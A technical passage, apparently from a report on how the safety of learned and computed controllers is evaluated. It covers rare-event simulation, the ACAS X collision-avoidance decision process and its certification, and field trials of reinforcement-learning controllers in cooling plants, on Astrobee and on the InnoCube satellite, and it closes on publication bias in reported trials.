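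Rare-event simulation makes failures more common, then corrects the estimated failure probability for the change. One form again uses importance weighting, but applies it to the environment's disturbances instead of the policy's choices. Suppose a simulated robot falls whenever a gust is more than four standard deviations above average, which happens in about 3 runs out of 100,000. The engineers draw gusts from a distribution centred on that threshold, so that half of the runs end in a fall. They weight each fall by its gust's probability density under the original distribution divided by its density under the new one. With 1,000 runs, the estimated probability is typically off by about 7%. Ordinary sampling would need about seven million runs for the same precision.

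Another form, splitting, divides a rare failure into a chain of less rare steps. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) applies it to failures in communication networks. An accident with a probability of one in a million might be divided into six stages, each reached from the one before it one time in ten. The simulator starts 1,000 runs, copies the roughly 100 that reach the first stage until there are 1,000 again, and continues from there. It needs about 6,000 partial runs, while ordinary sampling would produce only one accident per million complete runs.

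*Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) reports accurate estimates of failure probabilities from 1 in 100 down to 1 in 100,000 with relatively small samples, but its test cases are numerical engineering problems, not learned policies. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) uses test cases closer to robotics, namely simulated autonomous racing and a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground.

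It also warns that importance sampling can fail if the altered distribution does not cover all the important cases. Suppose the robot also falls in equally strong gusts from the opposite side. Simulations centred on the original gusts would almost never include these, so the estimate would be half the true probability, and the 1,000 runs would not reveal the error. *Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations* (2026) likewise says that when a neural network has learned the altered distribution, someone has to certify that it covers the failures.

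Like the certificates in *SMC-ES*, the estimate applies only to the simulator, so if strong gusts are ten times as common outdoors, the robot will fall about ten times as often as predicted.

### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

Prediction-powered inference uses real trials to correct the simulator's average error. The engineers run the policy in many simulated situations, then repeat some of them on the real robot. The estimate is:

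average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) over the repeated situations

If the policy succeeds in 70% of all simulated situations, but the real robot's success rate is 10 points below the simulator's in the situations tested on both, the estimate is 60%. This correction makes the estimate right on average, even if the simulator is badly biased. How much the simulator helps depends on how well it predicts which situations are difficult.

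*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* tested this on a robot arm that picks up objects. The real scores came from a set of about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. With 60 of these objects and no simulation, the 90% confidence interval for the policy's average score was 0.187 wide on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding simulated trials with 700 other objects narrowed it by 14.4%, to 0.16. The method saved over 25% of the hardware trials needed to reach the same width without simulation. For a second policy, it saved over 20%.

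Adding more simulation eventually stopped improving the result, because the uncertainty in the correction depends on the number of real trials. When the researchers left out the robot's most difficult starting position, the correlation between real and simulated scores fell to about −0.05 and the saving disappeared. The simulated scores distinguished hard positions from easy ones but did not predict the smaller differences that remained.

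Repeating each real trial in simulation is not always possible. Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *X4Val*, instead train a neural network to predict real results from whatever related data a company has, such as simulations, records of older policies or tests in another city. They then correct the network's average prediction using real trials that were not used in training. The method works even if the network is biased, but both the real trials and the situations the network makes predictions for must come from the conditions of use. In tests on autonomous driving and robot manipulation, the method reduced the variance of the estimate by up to 38.4%, equivalent to needing up to 38% fewer real trials.

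These savings help estimate average performance, but they do little for estimating the rate of rare accidents. If the simulator leaves out the cause of an accident and no accident happens in 60 real trials, the correction is zero. The accident rate could still be as high as 4.9%, the same bound as without a simulator. Even if the full 38% saving applied to accidents, showing a rate below one per million hours would take over 1.8 million hours of accident-free operation.

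## How an aircraft collision-avoidance system went from a small decision process into service

Jet airliners collide in mid-air about once per 650 million flight hours, according to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025). By the statistical rule of three, showing that a new system meets that rate would take almost two billion flight hours without a collision, or about 26 years of the world's current jet traffic. Regulators have nevertheless approved ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X), whose advice to pilots comes from a Markov decision process small enough to solve on a desktop computer.

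Of the small MDPs of this kind, ACAS X has come closest to protecting passengers. Its version for airliners, ACAS Xa, is approved in the United States and Europe, but in mid-2026 no airline was flying with it.

### The system it is meant to replace

Large airliners have carried an older system, TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), since the 1990s. It tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders. It can warn pilots to look out for another aircraft (a traffic alert) or instruct them to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed (a resolution advisory).

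TCAS projects both flight paths as straight lines. If the aircraft will soon pass too close to each other, it calculates the result of a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming the pilot responds after exactly five seconds. It picks the direction that gives more separation, then the gentlest advisory that gives enough separation. Katz and colleagues cite simulations in which TCAS cuts the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and both crews follow its advisories.

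The fixed assumptions cause trouble when people don't behave as assumed. Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend. The first crew followed an air traffic controller's instructions to descend instead, and the aircraft collided. TCAS could have prevented this by reversing its advice to the other crew, but its rules did not allow that. Its developers later added a rule for this situation, but each such change could affect the other rules in ways that were hard to predict.

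### An encounter as a decision process

Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory proposed computing the advice instead of writing rules for it. The early reports include Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010), in *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*, and Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos (2011), in *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming*. In the resulting MDP, five variables describe an encounter:

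- the difference in altitude between the two aircraft
- the vertical speed of the aircraft carrying the system
- the vertical speed of the other aircraft, called the intruder
- the previous advisory
- the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation.

The last variable, a countdown, keeps the model small. It replaces horizontal positions, headings and speeds, which would add several more dimensions, because a vertical advisory cannot control horizontal motion.

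*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) lists the actions as 16 possible advisories plus "clear of conflict". In the transition model, the intruder's vertical acceleration is random with a mean of zero, and the pilot's response delay is also random. The largest penalty is for a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally (about 30 and 150 metres). Issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory carries a small penalty.

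The designers divided each continuous variable into bins. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, report that the model had up to 10 million states. Dynamic programming, which works backwards from the moment of possible collision, solved it in about 10 minutes on a desktop computer. The resulting table took up about 300 megabytes and held a cost for every action in every state.

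Engineers compute the policy by solving the MDP in advance, then load the table onto the aircraft, as *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) describes. *ACAS X*, a project summary from the computing centre MGHPCC, calls the method machine learning, but no agent learned to avoid aircraft by trial and error. ACAS X is therefore direct evidence about controllers computed from a model, and only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning.

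### One encounter through the table

A toy version with one variable besides time shows how the table produces advice. Two aircraft will pass each other in three steps. At level 0 they are at the same altitude, and at level +1 the aircraft with the system is one level higher. Without an advisory, the aircraft with the system drifts up one level with probability 1/4, down one with probability 1/4, and otherwise stays. "Climb" shifts all three outcomes up one level, and "descend" shifts them down one. Ending at level 0 is a collision and carries a penalty of 100. Each step with an advisory carries a penalty of 10.

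| Level | 3 steps left | 2 steps left | 1 step left |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | silent (4.4) | silent (2.5) | silent (0) |
| +1 | silent (12.5) | climb (12.5) | climb (10) |
| 0 | silent (17.5) | silent (22.5) | climb or descend (35) |
| −1 | silent (12.5) | descend (12.5) | descend (10) |
| −2 | silent (4.4) | silent (2.5) | silent (0) |

The number in brackets is the expected cost of the best action. With one step left at level 0, silence has a 50% chance of collision, which gives an expected cost of 50. "Climb" has a fixed cost of 10 plus 25 for its 25% chance of collision, or 35 in total. The computer fills in the last column this way and uses it to calculate the column before.

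Suppose the aircraft start at the same level. With three steps left, the penalty is 17.5 for silence and 22.5 for "climb", so the system stays silent. The pilot's aircraft then drifts up to +1, where the penalty is 13.75 for silence and 12.5 for "climb", so the system tells the pilot to climb. The aircraft reaches +2, and the system goes silent again.

If the aircraft had stayed at level 0, the system would have waited again, because it may be clear which way to go after one more step. Kochenderfer and colleagues found the same delay in a simplified version of the ACAS X logic. The delay surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years.

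In encounters that start at level 0, this policy reduces the chance of collision from 31% to 6% and issues an average of 1.1 advisories. Climbing at every step would reduce the chance to 1.6% but would require three advisories every time. The choice between them depends on the penalties for a collision and for an advisory, which people have to set.

The 6% also depends on how the pilot responds. If pilots ignored 35% of advisories at random, the chance of collision would be 13.6% with the same table. The FAA (the US Federal Aviation Administration) put pilots' actual compliance with TCAS at 65% for climb advisories and 70% for descend advisories, according to The Air Current, an aviation news outlet. In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer warned that safety can suffer when pilots don't respond as assumed,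 and extended the method to account for uncertain responses.

### When the system is unsure where the aircraft are

Transponders report altitude in rounded steps, and estimates of an intruder's direction are poor. ACAS X therefore keeps a set of possible states with a probability for each. It calculates each action's average penalty across those states, weighted by probability, and picks the action with the lowest average.

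Suppose the toy encounter has two steps left and the aircraft is equally likely to be at +1 or −1. A "climb" advisory has a cost of 12.5 at +1 and 32.5 at −1, an average of 22.5. Issuing no advisory has a cost of 13.75 at either level, so the system issues none. It would have issued an advisory if the aircraft's level had been certain, whether +1 or −1.

This shortcut, called QMDP, is fast enough to run every second. But the values in the table were calculated on the assumption that the exact state will be available from the next step onwards. If the sensor readings stay just as uncertain, waiting is more dangerous than those values imply.

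### Testing outside the model

The developers tested the table in a more detailed model than the one they had used to compute it. They fitted this encounter model to nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. One statistical network generates the start of an encounter, and a second generates each following moment. Both preserve relationships in the data, such as aircraft tending to fly faster at higher altitudes. The developers were therefore testing whether the table transferred from a five-variable model to simulated traffic that resembled real traffic.

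The main safety measure is the risk ratio, the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. Kochenderfer and colleagues compared a prototype with TCAS:

| Measure | TCAS | ACAS X prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio | 0.0896 | 0.0480 |
| Alerts when aircraft pass 500 feet apart by design | 42,079 | 18,598 |
| Alerts when aircraft pass 1,000 feet apart by design | 2,023 | 444 |
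| Alerts on parallel runway approaches | 7,580 | 10,363 |

The risk ratios imply a 46% reduction in risk. The paper gives the reduction as 47% in one place and 54% in another, but 54% appears to be the remaining risk. The prototype did worse on parallel approaches because its developers had not included them in the model they optimized. The omission caused needless alerts during a test but no accident. A separate variant, ACAS Xo, now covers these approaches.

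The developers also replayed over 100,000 recorded encounters in which TCAS had issued an alert. These replays can show which alerts ACAS X would remove, but not how often it would issue an alert when TCAS had not.

The Air Current reports that ACAS X on airplanes produces 65% fewer nuisance alerts than TCAS and lowers the risk of collision by 20%, a smaller safety gain than the 46% figure. The tests may have used different encounters, so the difference does not mean that the system became less safe, but it is a reason not to treat either number as a forecast.

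### Fifteen months of tuning

The first table was not good enough. Katz and colleagues describe 15 months in which the team simulated each version, compared the results with its targets, and then changed the logic by hand or with an automated search. The right balance between safety and nuisance alerts also depended on what regulators, manufacturers and pilots' associations would accept. Dynamic programming finds the best policy for a given cost function, and the team kept changing that function until it produced a policy they wanted.

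The team also added handwritten penalties that the finished system applies when it looks up an advisory in the computed policy. These cover requirements that were hard to express in the MDP. One penalty discourages advisories to descend when the aircraft is at low altitude.

Reinforcement learning contributed to testing the system. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports work on prototypes of ACAS X in which a learning algorithm looked for the most likely ways to make the system fail.

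Two series of test flights then covered 279 scripted encounters to check the simulator and collect pilots' reactions. Even if these encounters had been a random sample with no failures, they would have shown only that the failure rate was below about 1.1%. In a later evaluation, pilots flew with ACAS Xa in ordinary traffic across the United States for nine months. These flights showed that the traffic alerts and the tracking software needed changes, which years of simulation had not made clear.

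### Where the proof and the table disagreed

Testing on random encounters can miss a bad entry in a table with millions of entries. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) instead worked out the geometric conditions under which each advisory is safe.

In a simplified case, two aircraft are flying level at the same altitude, and one receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. The pilot responds after 5 seconds and accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity. The aircraft needs about 3 seconds to reach the required speed and another 2.5 to complete the first 100 feet of climb. The advisory is therefore safe if at least 10.5 seconds remain before the aircraft meet and the other aircraft stays level. A checker can flag every state where the table gives the same advice with less time left.

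In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) had already examined a development version of the real system and found cases where its advice conflicted with their safety theorem.

Such a conflict is not always a mistake. With eight seconds left in the example, no ordinary climb or descent may be enough, so the table can only give the least bad advisory. The table also minimizes an average penalty, so it can allow a small chance of disaster that a theorem about every case would rule out. But if a different advisory would have been provably safe, the designers have a defect to fix that sampling might never have revealed.

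The proofs also depend on assumptions about how pilots and intruding aircraft behave. The ACAS Xu networks described earlier are compressed versions of a similar table for large drones.

### Approved but not installed

RTCA, which develops US standards for aviation equipment, accepted ACAS X on 20 September 2018. The FAA issued its technical standard for ACAS Xa in 2020 and stopped accepting applications for new TCAS designs in 2022, according to The Air Current. FlightGlobal reports that European Union rules have allowed the system since 10 March 2025.

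The standard sets performance requirements and tests, and it includes the logic as computer code, so manufacturers do not each invent their own. Regulators separately approve the equipment, its installation and crew procedures. No part of this process treats the policy's optimality in its MDP as proof that it is safe.

In June 2026, AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* (2026) reported that ACAS Xa was still not deployed, and The Air Current reported that the FAA had not certified any commercial version. These two reports contradict a less detailed claim by the International Federation of Airworthiness that the system is already replacing TCAS on commercial aircraft. The obstacle is mainly economic. US rules require ACAS Xa only on entirely new aircraft types, and a product manager at the manufacturer ACSS told AIN that he expects ACAS Xa between 2035 and 2040 unless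 there is a new mandate.

### What monitoring has shown

ACAS X has no service record yet, so the only one available is for TCAS. Whenever TCAS issues a resolution advisory, it broadcasts a report, and an FAA programme collects these reports together with radar data. Over more than four years, 51% of US advisories came from aircraft deliberately passing 500 feet apart in good visibility. The ACAS X developers used this record to decide which needless alerts to remove first.

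A different problem is that TCAS gives no instructions to climb or descend when an aircraft is below 1,000 feet. On 29 January 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided about 300 feet above the ground near Washington, D.C., killing 67 people. TCAS gave the airliner's crew a traffic alert about 19 seconds before impact, but the airliner was too low for it to issue an instruction.

ACAS Xa has the same limit, which its designers kept so that crews trained on TCAS would not face different behaviour. The FAA's programme manager, quoted in FlightGlobal's *Collision-avoidance*, told investigators that ACAS Xa would also have given only a traffic alert. Improving the table could not have changed this, because a fixed rule overrides it at that height.

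Simulations of ACAS Xr, a variant for helicopters, were more promising. A prototype would have alerted the helicopter's crew 73 seconds before the collision. The NTSB (2026), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, has recommended that the FAA require ACAS X on new and existing airliners and study a lower limit for advisories. It also recommended that the FAA require ACAS Xr on helicopters in the busiest airspace once the Xr standard is ready.

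### What other applications lack

The method has transferred better than any particular policy. Engineers have applied it to drones and helicopters with new variables and advisories, while the early policy tables for airliners needed repeated correction.

ACAS X could go from a small decision process into service partly because the problem splits into small parts. Vertical advice needs five variables, and the horizontal advice for drones needs seven. When several intruders are present, ACAS X evaluates each one separately and picks the action whose worst result is best. This shortcut is reasonable in the sky, where a second intruder is rare, but much less reasonable for a car on a street full of pedestrians. A humanoid robot's controller cannot treat the legs as separate problems either, because moving one affects the whole body's balance.

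The physics is also well known, so engineers can calculate where an aircraft will be ten seconds after its crew pulls up. This lets them replay a recorded encounter with different advice. They have to assume how the other aircraft reacts, but they don't need records of pilots who received that advice. In diabetes care, by contrast, the response to a dose varies from patient to patient, and researchers can't tell from a record of one dose what another would have done.

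ACAS X also had decades of alert reports from its predecessor, a record that a new kind of machine lacks. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that there may be too little data for an accurate encounter model for new types of aircraft, in which case designers have to rely on expert judgement.

The most important difference is probably that ACAS X is surrounded by other safeguards. Flight rules, air traffic controllers and pilots keep aircraft apart nearly all the time, and ACAS X matters only when they have failed. A risk ratio of 0.048 means that about 5% of the original danger remains. This is a large improvement for a last line of defence, but a walking robot or an insulin pump that mishandled 5% of dangerous situations would be unacceptable, because its policy is in control all day. Pilots add further protection because they can reject bad advice, but this freedom also allows about a third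 of them to ignore an advisory.

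## Learned controllers in service

Unlike ACAS X, which only advises pilots, a few policies trained with reinforcement learning have controlled real equipment directly. Four cases have enough published detail to compare: two cooling projects, a flying robot on the International Space Station and a small satellite. A fifth, a fighter jet, shows how far engineers have tested a safety filter in flight. All five were trials, so "in service" applies only loosely.

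### Cooling two buildings without a simulator

Many large buildings cool their air with chilled water from a central plant. Fixed rules usually determine how many chillers run and how cold the water should be. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane replaced these rules with a learned controller, BCOOLER, at a university campus and at a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

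The team had no accurate simulator of either plant, so BCOOLER learned from operating records. Every five minutes, it did the following:

1. It generated about 100,000 combinations of 12 settings, all of which satisfied 59 fixed constraints.
2. A group of neural networks predicted each combination's energy use and its effect on measurements, such as water temperatures, that had to stay within 24 limits.
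3. It discarded any combination that the networks predicted would break a limit, with a margin that grew with their disagreement.
4. It usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, and occasionally tried a less certain one in order to learn.

The building's management system then checked the choice and could change it. The networks retrained every day on all the data collected so far.

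The constraints on the settings always held, because BCOOLER excluded any combination that broke them. The limits on measurements held only if the networks' predictions were right. Early versions of the networks often predicted energy use from the plant's condition alone, without using the settings, because the old rules had kept many settings constant and the records contained little information about the effect of changing them. These predictions were accurate on the old records, so ordinary accuracy tests did not reveal the fault, but they gave BCOOLER no basis for choosing settings. The team found the fault by changing one setting at a time, for example moving a chiller's target temperature by half a degree Fahrenheit, and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected.

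Each trial lasted three months, with BCOOLER and the old rules in control on alternate days. BCOOLER used 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less in the complex, after adjusting for outdoor temperature and cooling demand. Trane had tuned the rules beforehand, so this was a fairly demanding comparison.

Luo and colleagues also compared how often the two controllers broke the limits on measurements, which few deployment reports do. At one site, BCOOLER stayed within the limits most of the time, at about the same rate as the rule-based controller. But some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them, and the team revised those limits with Trane during the project. The revisions may have been sensible, but they changed what counted as a violation, and the final record depends partly on that change.

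The limits were difficult to write down. Facility managers could recognise a problem when they saw one, but even with years of experience with the building, they could not list every possible problem in advance. This is the same missing-cost problem as in the icy grid. Some combinations of constraints also left BCOOLER with no permitted action.

The plant also changed during the trials. Temperature sensors drifted, and engineers altered the software that passed BCOOLER's commands to the equipment several times. Daily retraining helped the controller adapt to these changes, but it also meant that the policy in the last week differed from the one in the first. The trials are therefore much stronger evidence about the procedure that produced the policies than about any single policy.

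Google's own data centres are the more famous example of learned cooling. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) recounts that a 40% cut in cooling energy, reported in 2016, later drew criticism for its lack of peer review and reproducibility. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts BCOOLER as reinforcement learning but excludes Google's data centres because no public primary source confirms what kind of controller they used. BCOOLER's developers, some of whom worked at Google, describe their algorithm as similar to the one in the data centres. That is some evidence that the data centres used reinforcement learning, but judging the controller's safety would still require a published record of how often the servers got too hot.

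### Two server rooms in China

*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a better-documented data-centre trial, which took place in China between January and December 2024. The learned policy set the fan speed and water valve of each air-cooling unit in two server rooms of a large commercial data centre. Each room had 10 or 11 units, and each unit had previously adjusted itself using its own local sensors.

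Zhan and colleagues also trained without a simulator, because they considered existing simulators of server rooms too inaccurate. A policy that learns only from old records tends to overrate actions that rarely appear in them. To counter this, they penalized departures from the recorded actions and added a check based on physics. They trained one model to predict how the room's state changes from one moment to the next, and another to predict the same change backwards in time. The two predictions should cancel out. Where they don't, the models are probably unreliable, so they reduced the policy's reward there. SPiDR similarly penalizes disagreement between simulators.

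The reward included a penalty that grew as the air in front of the servers approached and passed its temperature limit. The paper's main text describes no separate component that blocked unsafe actions. The protection came largely from the data centre's operator, who at first let the policy control only 4 of the 11 units in a room. The other 7 kept their old controllers and could presumably compensate for some of the policy's mistakes. After these tests went well, the operator let the policy control 6 units and then all 11.

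The policy ran for more than 2,000 hours without a temperature violation. The cooling units used 14% to 21% less energy relative to the servers. In one room, where the servers drew roughly 550 kilowatts, the cooling units drew about 20 kilowatts instead of 24.

The 21% saving is less certain than it looks, because it comes from comparing one day in November with two days in May and counts only the energy used by the units in the room. The policy saved fan power partly by opening the water valves wider, which can increase the load on chillers elsewhere in the building, although Zhan and colleagues expect this effect to be small. The company Global Data Solutions partly funded the work, supported the experiments and employed four of the authors.

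The safety record does not depend on those comparisons, but it covers only 2,000 hours. By the rule of three, a record that short is compatible with a violation about once every four weeks. The policy also controlled only some of the units for part of the 2,000 hours.

### Seven minutes on the space station

Astrobee is a cube-shaped robot, about 30 centimetres wide, that uses fans to fly inside the International Space Station. On 27 May 2025, a team from the US Naval Research Laboratory flew one with a learned policy. Chapin, Stewart and colleagues believe this was the first time reinforcement learning had controlled a free-flying robot in space (*Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing*, 2025).

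The policy was trained in a weightless simulation with varied destinations and, in some experiments, varied mass. It was then tested in NASA's Astrobee simulator and on a real Astrobee floating on a cushion of air above a granite table. In these tests the policy reached its targets, but it drifted sideways or rotated more than the standard controller did.

In orbit, the policy replaced only the part of Astrobee's software that calculates forces and torques. The existing software still estimated the robot's position and drove the fans. A monitor compared the robot's position error with a threshold and could return control to the standard controller.

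The test lasted about seven minutes and included eight simple manoeuvres. The robot undocked, moved half a metre, turned 20 degrees each way and tried to dock. The first attempt failed. The monitor detected that the position error was too large and switched to the standard controller, which held the robot still. An operator then started a second attempt, which succeeded even though the communication link dropped out.

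Chapin and colleagues could not determine the cause of the failure but suspect that the robot misjudged its position. They also report that the policy flew less accurately than the standard controller, as the earlier tests had suggested. The simulator and the granite table were therefore useful for predicting ordinary performance, but they did not prepare the policy for whatever went wrong at the dock. One failure in eight attempts is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 47%, and that figure assumes the eight manoeuvres were equally difficult, which they were not.

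### A satellite that can safely tumble

InnoCube is a 4.2-kilogram satellite that two German universities launched in January 2025. It turns by speeding up or slowing down three small wheels, which makes its body rotate the other way. In *LeLaR*, Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network in simulation to control these wheels, then uploaded it and used it to point the satellite in a chosen direction.

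After launch but before the first test, the team tightened the safety limits. The policy had trained with wheel speeds of up to 16,400 revolutions per minute, but the new limits were 1,500 for two wheels and 700 for the third. Software capped any command that would exceed them. A separate monitor, the Safety Cage, would switch the controller off if the satellite rotated faster than 20 degrees per second. The team also limited each experiment to 15 minutes.

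The original policy flew first, on 30 October 2025, under even stricter caps. It brought the satellite to within 1 degree of its target in 114 seconds, although it had never trained with caps. The team then trained it further in simulation, with the new limits and a penalty for rotating faster than 10 degrees per second. They tested the new version in December.

The real wheels behaved differently from the simulated ones. A wheel could take up to 20 seconds to respond after being switched on. The measured speed sometimes jumped by more than 150 revolutions per minute when the real speed had not changed. At low speeds, a wheel could fail to respond to commands for several seconds. The team deliberately left these effects out of the simulator to test whether the policy would work despite them.

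The learned controller worked on the real satellite, but more slowly than in simulation. Over seven turns, the satellite took an average of 66 seconds to settle within 1 degree, compared with 34 seconds in a simulation of the same turns. Once settled, it pointed about as accurately as in simulation. It also settled in all six turns of a more varied series.

The satellite's standard controller settled within 1 degree in only three of the seven turns and two of the six. This comparison favors the learned policy, because the satellite's main mission needed an accuracy of only 17 degrees at best and so nobody had tuned the standard controller for this task. Djebko and colleagues present the standard controller's results only as a reference. They measured every angle by adding up gyroscope readings, because InnoCube has no accurate way to find its absolute direction. A slow error in the gyroscope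 would have affected both the controller and the measurements.

The Safety Cage never had to switch the policy off, but much of the protection came from the caps on wheel speed. The published masses and speeds imply that a wheel at 1,500 revolutions per minute, the cap on two of the axes, can rotate the satellite at about 12 degrees per second if both start at rest. No policy, however badly trained, could therefore have broken the rotation limit on those axes from rest. On the third axis, a wheel at its cap of 700 revolutions per minute can rotate the satellite at about 24 degrees per second, which is enough to break the limit, so the monitor still mattered there.

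### A fighter jet with a human at the controls

The X-62A VISTA is a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test autonomous flight. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as the state of the art in AI-controlled air combat and reports that it can take part in live engagements with another aircraft. According to the paper, these trials do not include real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative adversaries.

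The best public evidence about the jet's safety concerns a filter based on control barrier functions. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), engineers report flying the filter over two weeks in September 2024 with a human pilot rather than a learned controller. It passed all 14 planned tests, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the safety limits. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) combined such a filter with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, but only in a simulation of the X-62A.

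Such a filter limits commands regardless of their source, so a hostile human pilot tests it well. A neural network might still cause problems that a person would not, for example by reversing its commands faster than a hand can move a stick. Together, the two sets of results make a safe flight with a learned policy more plausible, but neither documents such a flight.

### How much of the safety came from the policy

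| System | Before deployment | Protection around the policy | Time in use | Reported problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCOOLER, two chiller plants | trained on plant records, then retrained daily | fixed constraints on settings, predicted limits, checks by the building's system | 3 months per site, on alternate days | broke some limits, about as often as the old rules |
| Server-room cooling | trained on plant records | control of a few units at first | over 2,000 hours | no temperature violations |
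| Astrobee | trained in simulation, tested on the ground | error monitor and standard controller | about 7 minutes | one failed docking, with a safe recovery |
| InnoCube | trained in simulation, then retrained for new limits | capped wheels, automatic switch-off | sessions of up to 15 minutes | slower than simulated, no switch-off |
| X-62A filter | learned policy flown in simulation only | safety filter | 14 flight tests with a human pilot | none |

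Nobody would switch off a learned policy's protection on a working satellite or in an occupied building, although that would be the obvious way to separate the policy's contribution from the protection's. Luo and colleagues also explain that they could not measure the effect of each precaution they took, because the trials were short and conditions kept changing.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the policy matters. Zhan and colleagues built a small test room with 22 servers and one cooling unit, where they could safely compare several learning methods. Their own method never let the air temperature exceed its limit in six-hour tests, while two others did poorly at keeping it below the limit. The room was the same, so the difference came from the policies. Other evidence suggests that the layers around the policy matter. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*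 (2026) describes earlier work in which a controller first imitated an existing one and then had its actions corrected before use. This approach led to far fewer temperature violations than adding a penalty to the reward.

On Astrobee, the monitor and the standard controller clearly prevented a worse outcome. On InnoCube, the monitor never intervened, which could mean that the policy was good or that the tests were too easy to challenge it. The InnoCube flights therefore provide no evidence that the monitor would have worked.

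Such records would be much more informative if they counted interventions. Suppose a policy triggers its monitor once per 1,000 hours, and the monitor fails to prevent harm in 1 out of 100 such cases. If the two kinds of failure are independent, harm occurs about once per 100,000 hours. Operators could estimate the first rate from a few months of use and the second by feeding the monitor simulated faults. A report that gives only the number of accidents, which is usually zero, includes neither rate.

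The assumption that the safeguards are independent of the learned policy is a weak point in both space trials. Astrobee's policy, monitor and standard controller all relied on the robot's estimate of its own position. An error in that estimate is the suspected cause of the failed docking, and a larger error could have made all three fail at once. InnoCube's monitor and learned policy both used the gyroscope.

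The choice of machine also contributed to safety. InnoCube has solar panels on every long side, so it can tumble without running out of power. Astrobee can hover, and letting an office get too warm for an hour does little harm. Most of these teams chose systems in which handing control back was easy, and their results provide little evidence about systems where it isn't.

In the trials on Astrobee and InnoCube, policies trained in simulation worked on the real machines, with some loss of accuracy or speed. BCOOLER is evidence that a method transferred, since the same algorithm learned separately at two plants. The firmest guarantees were limits on commands, such as BCOOLER's fixed constraints and the caps on InnoCube's wheels. These limits carry over easily because, unlike limits on outcomes such as room temperature, they don't depend on a model of the environment.

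### The trials that nobody reports

All of these reports come from the teams that built the controllers, and teams whose trials go badly have less reason to write a paper. *LeLaR* mentions one example, an earlier project that planned to test a learned attitude controller on a European Space Agency satellite but never got the complete system beyond simulation and ground tests.

Selection like this can make a clean record almost meaningless. Suppose 100 teams each run one trial, and 30 of the trials end in a serious fault. If only the successful teams publish, readers find 70 papers that report no serious faults. The formula for clean records would then give an upper bound of 4.2% on the failure rate, although the true rate is 30%.

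The best data on reporting come from heating and cooling. *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* (Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 104 papers that describe 206 tests in real buildings. Some tests used reinforcement learning, and others used model predictive control, which plans ahead with an explicit model and repeatedly updates the plan. Only 4% of the research papers on the two methods were field studies.

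Khabbazi and colleagues found that 71% of the field studies used procedures that could give unreliable results. Three choices went along with larger reported savings:

- **Comparing a real building with a simulated one.** Researchers have to tune the simulation of the old controller by hand. Khabbazi and colleagues don't accuse anyone of cheating, but they note that pressure to publish could bias this tuning without anyone intending it.
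- **Controlling only part of a building.** In commercial buildings, these tests reported average energy savings of 27%, against 13% for whole buildings. A cooler room draws heat from its neighbours, whose extra heating the study may not count.
- **Testing for less than a week.** In homes, average cost savings were 57% in short tests and 22% in longer ones. A short test can use up heat stored in the walls and leave the old controller to replace it afterwards.

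The server-room trial in China has a mild version of the second problem, because it measured the energy used by the cooling units but not by the chillers that supplied them.

Khabbazi and colleagues removed the unreliable tests and were left with 53, with energy savings ranging from −0.4% to 60.4%. The worst published result was therefore almost break-even. New controllers in real buildings must sometimes waste a lot of energy, so this range suggests that many bad results were never published. Another explanation is that teams stop or fix a failing controller before the measured period begins. Either way, the published average is probably too high. Only 9% of the papers gave a confidence interval for their savings.

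Nearly every paper reports energy savings, but most give no rate of violations, overrides or emergency shutdowns. A disaster in a well-known project, such as a destroyed satellite or an overheated data centre, would probably attract attention even if no one wrote a paper about it. But an operator can quietly end a trial after a few alarming moments, and those moments are the best available information about how often a disaster might follow.

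### What a safety case requires

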